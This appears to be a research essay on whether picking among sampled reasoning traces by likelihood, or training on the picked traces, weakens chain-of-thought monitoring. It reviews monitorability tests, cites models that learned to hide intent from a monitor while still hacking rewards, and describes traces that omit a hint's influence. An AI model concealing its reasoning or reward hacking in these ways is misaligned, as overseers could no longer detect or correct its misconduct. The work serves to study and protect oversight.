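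The closest study, Mehta's *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026), examined majority vote, using 1, 5 or 20 traces for each of 100 GSM8K problems. Mehta counted a trace as faithful if the model gave a different answer when told to skip the reasoning. With five traces instead of one, the faithful share rose from 27% to 89% for Claude Opus 4.5 and fell from 54% to 51% for GPT-5.2. But Mehta applied the test to every sampled trace, whether or not its answer won the vote, so the number of traces should not affect the expected share. The jump to 89% suggests a measurement fault, as does Claude's low accuracy of 78% on grade-school arithmetic.

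*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) distinguishes whether a trace reflects the model's computation (faithfulness), whether the trace is disclosed (visibility), and whether a monitor can reach the right verdict from it (monitorability). Evidence that a trace is faithful does not establish that it is monitorable, or vice versa. Best-of-N selection directly affects visibility, because the rejected traces may never reach the monitor.

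### How researchers test monitorability

OpenAI built 13 evaluations of three types:

- Intervention tests. Researchers change the input, for example by adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell from the trace that the hint changed the answer.
- Process tests. Experts list the possible ways to solve a problem, such as the theorems that would work, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
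- Outcome-property tests. Researchers measure a property of the output, such as whether a program cheats, and the monitor has to predict it.

*The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) applied six of these evaluations to 12 models. It scores process tests by sensitivity, the share of true cases that the monitor detects. It scores outcome-property tests by the g-mean, the geometric mean of sensitivity and specificity, where specificity is the share of clean cases that the monitor clears. g-mean² is therefore sensitivity times specificity. A monitor that detects 80% of cheating programs and clears 90% of clean ones has a g-mean² of 0.72, while one that flags everything has a g-mean² of 0.

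Intervention tests are harder to score, because a model that gives the hinted answer might have given it anyway. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, set out the formula that OpenAI's researchers devised for this case. Let a be the share of responses that give the hinted answer when the hint is present, and b the share when it is absent. At least (a − b) / a of the hinted answers are then due to the hint. If the monitor reports an influence in a share f of the hinted answers,

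true positive rate = min(1, f ÷ [(a − b) / a])

g-mean² = true positive rate × √(c₀ × c₁)

Here c₀ is the share of responses the monitor clears when there was no hint, and c₁ is the share it clears when there was a hint but the response gave a different answer.

Suppose a hint raises the share of responses that give the hinted answer from 20% to 50%. The hint then accounts for at least 60% of the hinted answers. If the monitor flags 45% of all hinted answers, the true positive rate is 0.45/0.60 = 0.75. With c₀ at 0.95 and c₁ at 0.90, g-mean² is 0.69.

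The formula can mislead when applied to selected traces. If selection raises the hinted answer from 50% to 80% of responses when the hint is present, at least 75% of those answers are due to the hint. A monitor that still flags 45% of them now has a true positive rate of 0.60, although the traces may reveal the hint's influence as openly as before. The cap at 1 can also hide a real loss. In the original example, a fall in f from 90% to 65% would leave the true positive rate at 1, because both figures exceed 60%. A study of selection should therefore report f as well as g-mean².

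### Longer reasoning at test time

OpenAI found that models generally become easier to monitor as they reason for longer. In one experiment, it trained a family of models spanning a hundredfold range of pretraining compute and ran each at several levels of reasoning effort. A smaller model at high effort could roughly match a larger one at low effort and was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra compute needed to use the smaller model a monitorability tax. It trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one was well off the trend.

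These comparisons are between effort settings and between models. Best-of-N chooses among traces for the same prompt, and the comparisons do not show that the longer of two such traces is easier to monitor. A model may write out more of its reasoning at higher effort, but when two samples at the same effort differ in length, it may be mainly because one repeats itself more.

The effect should also depend on the type of test. Short traces that skip steps are likely to do worst on process tests, where the monitor looks for those steps. An intervention test may need only one sentence that mentions the hint, so a short trace could still pass.

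A developer could also try to recover what a short trace leaves out by asking the model follow-up questions. OpenAI's researchers asked models questions such as whether they had used a hint, and gave the monitor the new reasoning as well. This helped most at low reasoning effort, and repeating the question helped further. The gain was smaller when the monitor saw the model's reply but not the new reasoning. After best-of-N, a developer would need to question the model only about the selected trace, which takes little compute compared with drawing 32 traces. The results are preliminary, and OpenAI tried only a few question formats.

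### Training models to write shorter traces

Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained three reasoning models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics, using reinforcement learning with three kinds of pressure on length:

- ThinkPrune cuts every response off at a fixed limit, so only responses that would exceed the limit lose reward.
- L1 states a target length in the prompt and penalizes any deviation from it. The researchers tested targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens.
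- GLP compares responses to the same problem. The shortest gets a bonus and the longest a penalty of equal size, except that wrong answers never earn a bonus.

GLP is the closest to selection by summed log-likelihood S, since it also favors the shorter of several attempts at one question. Unlike selection by S, it checks the answer first and then changes the model.

The researchers tested monitorability with two kinds of cue. In one test, they gave the model information about a user's views while it helped the user make a decision, to see whether it would adjust its answer to please the user. In the other, 150 medical questions came with a sentence that supported a wrong option, such as a claim that most colleagues believed it was correct. A DeepSeek model read only the trace and judged whether the cue had influenced the answer.

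The trained models mostly remained monitorable. On the test with user views, no trained model's g-mean² fell more than 0.08 below its original's, even though some traces were 70% shorter. On the medical questions, most trained models lost 0.1 or less. The exception was L1 with a 512-token target, which lowered the score by more than 0.2 on all three models. On Qwen3-4B, the score fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

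These losses depended more on how far training had shortened traces relative to the original model (correlation 0.68) than on how many tokens were left. Olmo3-7B with the 512-token target wrote longer traces than Qwen3-8B trained with ThinkPrune, yet scored 0.49 compared with 0.83. The experiments used small models and one monitor, and did not include long tasks in which an agent uses tools, where misconduct could do more damage.

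Shortened traces hid the cue's influence differently in the two models. With the 512-token target, the monitor judged that Qwen3-8B had ignored the cue in 40% of the responses that gave the cued answer, up from 6%. Qwen3-4B mentioned the cue but treated it as agreeing with a medical argument in 37% of its responses that gave the cued answer, up from 11%. A search for mentions of the cue would miss this second kind.

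Lewis-Lim and colleagues describe two earlier studies, each of a single length penalty, with different results. MacDermott and colleagues (2025) found no consistent effect on monitorability, while Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) found a reduction in toy tasks. The evidence therefore gives more reason for concern about severe shortening than moderate shortening.

How much selection would shorten traces depends on the model. In the PiCSAR experiments, the gap in length between top-ranked and bottom-ranked traces was small for Gemma-2-9B and large for Llama-3.1-8B. If shortening by selection had the same effect as shortening by training, the risk would be greatest for models whose samples vary widely in length.

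Training also reduced faithfulness in 11 of 15 settings. Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured faithfulness by whether a trace helped other models predict the answer to a related question. The main cause of the drop was that the trained models answered less consistently, which makes any explanation less useful for predicting their behavior. There is little reason to expect selection to have this effect, because best-of-N by S returns the mode as N grows, so its answers should become more consistent.

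### What choosing among finished traces could hide

Selection can hide a hint's influence only when some traces mention the hint and others do not. *Thought Branches* (2025) discusses cases where a hint shifts a model's answers although the trace never mentions it. If no trace mentions the hint, its influence is already hidden before selection.

Suppose a hint determined the answer and 90% of the traces mention it. A trace chosen at random omits the hint 10% of the time. In the worst case, the score always ranks a trace that omits the hint above those that mention it. The top-ranked of 32 traces then omits the hint whenever at least one of them does, which happens 97% of the time.

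The likely effect is much smaller and depends on how much a mention changes S compared with everything else that changes it. Suppose S has a standard deviation of 60 within each group of traces, which is roughly the figure in the earlier example of traces averaging 600 tokens. If scores follow a normal distribution, selecting the highest S from 32 gives these results:

| What traces with a mention add | Effect on S | Selected traces that omit the hint |
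|---|---|---|
| Nothing that affects S | 0 | 10% |
| One sentence of 33 tokens at −0.3 each | −10 | 13% |
| A discussion of 200 tokens at −0.3 each | −60 | 41% |

A passing mention of the hint barely affects whether a trace is selected, but a trace with a long discussion of whether to follow the hint is noticeably less likely to be selected. Such a trace may also be the most useful to a monitor, because it shows how the hint affected the decision.

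The effect could also go the other way. A trace that defers to the hint in one sentence can be shorter than one that gives a medical argument for the same wrong answer. Mentioning the hint also makes the hinted answer easier to predict. In such cases S would favor the trace that is more open about the hint.

The effect of likelihood-based selection on monitoring may depend largely on whether the model needs to write its reasoning down. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) notes that earlier demonstrations of monitoring failure all came from tasks where the model could reach the answer without a trace. On such tasks, a trace can leave out the real reason without reducing accuracy. The paper adds cases in which the model needed its trace and the monitor still missed an influence. A trace can contain every step of a calculation without showing why the model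 chose that calculation.

A developer could have the monitor read all 32 traces. If each trace has an independent 10% chance of mentioning an influence, the chance of seeing at least one mention rises from 10% with one trace to 97% with 32. But false alarms also become more likely. When there is no influence to find, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of traces would flag at least one of 32 on about 28% of questions. The developer would have to set a higher threshold, such as several flagged traces, and the monitor would have to read 32 times as many traces.

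Some systems never finish the traces they reject. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* describes a DeepConf mode that stops a trace as soon as its confidence over a recent window falls below a threshold. The log then contains a fragment with no answer, and a monitor cannot tell what the model would have gone on to do.

### Averaged scores and padded traces

Selection by average log-likelihood can favor long, predictable traces, including padded ones. Padding gives the monitor more to read but no new information. A longer trace has more room for an admission, but Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that absolute length was a poor guide to monitorability, and the extra text in OpenAI's experiments came from more reasoning rather than padding.

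Ranking by average log-probability can also penalize a trace for containing a sentence that reveals a plan to cheat or reliance on a hint, because that sentence may be hard to predict from the mathematics around it. Suppose the sentence has 30 tokens that average −1.5, and the rest of the trace averages −0.3. If the rest is 1,000 tokens long, the sentence lowers the trace's average to −0.335. If the rest is 10,000 tokens long, the average falls only to −0.304. Selection by this average would therefore tend to discard short traces that contain an admission, and keep traces without one or very long traces in which the monitor has to find it.

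The average's bias toward long steps could have a similar effect, because a model that hesitates over whether to follow a hint may write many short sentences that begin with "Wait" or "But". A score based on the least confident window would penalize hesitation even more, because one hesitant passage could eliminate the whole trace. All of this assumes that admissions and hesitation are less predictable than ordinary reasoning. Nobody has measured this, but it would be easy to check by comparing the log-probabilities of sentences that a monitor flags with those of neighboring sentences.

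### From selection to training

Choosing among samples doesn't change the model, so if the developer turns selection off, new traces come from the same distribution as before. The rejected traces also still show how often the model mentions an influence. Training on the selected traces removes this safeguard, because the model learns to write more traces like them.

Repeated rounds of selection and training could make a small bias grow. In the example with a one-sentence mention, selection raised the omission rate from 10% to 13%, which multiplies the odds of an omission by about 1.4. If a developer trains the model to reproduce the selected traces, then samples and selects again, and every round has the same effect on the odds, the omission rate reaches about 37% after five rounds. This is only an illustration, because real training would not copy the traces perfectly and the spread of S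 would change as the model did.

Experiments with other rewards show that training can make traces less informative. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers added a monitor's verdict on the trace to the reward. A little of this training improved the models' behavior, but too much taught them to hide their intent in the trace while still hacking the reward at a significant rate. The researchers suggest that developers may have to avoid strong optimization pressure on the trace.

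Training only on outputs does not fully avoid the problem. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways in which rewarding safe-looking outputs can also make traces look safe. The model may generalize from safe-looking outputs to safe-looking traces. Safe-looking traces may also make safe outputs more likely, so training reinforces both. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies rewards that do not match what the developer wants as another possible cause.

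S depends on every token of the trace, so training on traces selected by S puts direct pressure on the trace. The length penalties that Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested act only on length, whereas S also acts on wording, since it favors wording to which the model already assigns high probability. Unlike a monitor in the reward, S does not specifically punish admissions, so the pressure to conceal should be weaker. How strong it is in practice is unknown.

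### Rewarding a trace for making the answer likely

Training with a likelihood reward can nearly eliminate traces, even when the reward does not count their tokens. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, trained two 3-billion-parameter models with the reward

reward = log p(reference answer | question, trace)

This sum covers only the tokens of the reference answer, which is the same for every trace written for a question, so the arithmetic that lowers S does not penalize longer traces here. The researchers compared this reward with the probability itself, without the logarithm. The table gives the average trace length in tokens, including about five for formatting.

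| Model and data | Before training | Log-probability reward | Probability reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, proofs | 474 | 9 | 470 |
| Qwen, proofs | 226 | 5 | 225 |
| Llama, general instructions | 134 | 14 | 59 |
| Qwen, general instructions | 84 | 17 | 17 |
| Llama, MATH | 327 | 299 | 314 |
| Qwen, MATH | 222 | 381 | 429 |

When models were trained with the log-probability reward on MATH, where reference answers are short, their traces became shorter at first and then recovered. On proofs and general instructions, which have long reference answers, the traces became much shorter and stayed that way. These models then predicted the reference answers about as well as models trained to answer without any trace. A monitor would have had almost no reasoning to read, and the problem was not visible in the reward.

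Kwiatkowski and colleagues say they have "no complete explanation" for the shortening, but they do have evidence about how it starts. They drew 1,000 traces for each of 100 problems from the untrained models and found that, within a problem, shorter traces tended to make the reference answer more probable. On proofs, pooling the problems hid this relation and produced a slightly positive correlation between length and the answer's probability. Reinforcement learning compares traces for the same problem, so the negative correlation within problems pushes the model toward short traces.

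It is less clear why long traces did not become useful later in training. The researchers suggest that the model may need more training to learn which parts of a long trace help, or that it may reason internally while writing a long answer. The second possibility would be worse for monitoring, because the reasoning would continue without being visible in the text.

Attempts to keep the traces long did not improve the results. Penalizing traces below a minimum length, or keeping the model closer to its original version, prevented the collapse in length but made the reference answers less probable. When the model was first trained to predict answers that follow a trace, the length stabilized at about 100 to 200 tokens, but the model did no better than one trained without traces.

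The finding is relevant to selection because PiCSAR's second term also measures the probability of an answer given the trace. That term uses the model's own answer, which is usually short, so the finding may not apply to it. Still, a score can favor short traces without summing over their tokens, so a developer should measure how an answer-based score varies with trace length within each question before treating it as neutral to length.

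### An experiment that would settle the question

A direct test needs no new method, only a large set of saved traces and an existing monitor. It could run as follows:

1. Take questions from all three types of monitorability test. For the intervention tests, draw 64 traces per question with the hint and 64 without it, and save every trace with the log-probability of each token.
2. Set aside half of the traces to identify the questions on which the hint changes the answer. Use the same questions for every selection rule.
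3. From the remaining 32 traces in each group, select one by S, one by average log-likelihood, one by the probability of the answer, one for being the shortest and one at random.
4. Have monitors from several model families read all the traces without knowing which ones the rules selected.
5. For each rule, report g-mean², the share of hinted answers that the monitor flags, accuracy and average length.

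Lewis-Lim and colleagues took a precaution similar to step 2: they used separate samples to choose eligible questions. Without this precaution, each rule could have a different set of questions, and the scores would not be comparable.

Several controls would show what causes any difference. Researchers should compare each selected trace with random traces that reach the same answer, because a rule that picks more hinted answers changes the score even if it has no effect on how openly traces mention the hint. Comparing traces of similar length would show whether likelihood has an effect beyond length. Researchers could also delete random sentences from a longer trace until it is as short as the selected one. If the monitor does equally well on both, the loss comes from having less text. If it does worse on the selected trace, the rule favors traces that omit the hint's influence.

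This design needs the rejected traces to measure how often the model mentions the hint before selection. The difference between that rate and the rate among selected traces is the effect of selection. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) treats monitoring as a chain of five conditions and, when several indicators signal trouble, looks for the earliest condition that failed. Complete logs, including the rejected traces, help locate a failure here too, because researchers can check in order whether the model wrote the influence down, whether selection discarded the traces that mentioned it, and whether the monitor missed it in the traces that remained.

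Detecting a rise in omissions from 10% to 13% with 80% power would take about 1,800 influenced answers under each of two rules. Using the saved traces to estimate the baseline precisely would roughly halve that number. Detecting a rise from 10% to 41% would take about 30 under each rule. The 150 medical questions in the length-penalty study could therefore be enough to detect a severe effect of selection, but probably not a mild one.

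A second stage would test whether training on the selected traces changes the model. The researchers would fine-tune a separate copy of the model on the traces each rule selected, and another copy on random traces for the same questions. They would then draw single, unselected traces from every copy and repeat the monitorability tests. If the copy trained on high-S traces mentions hints less often than the copy trained on random ones, training on selected traces has changed the model, and saving its rejected traces will no longer recover what the original model would have written.
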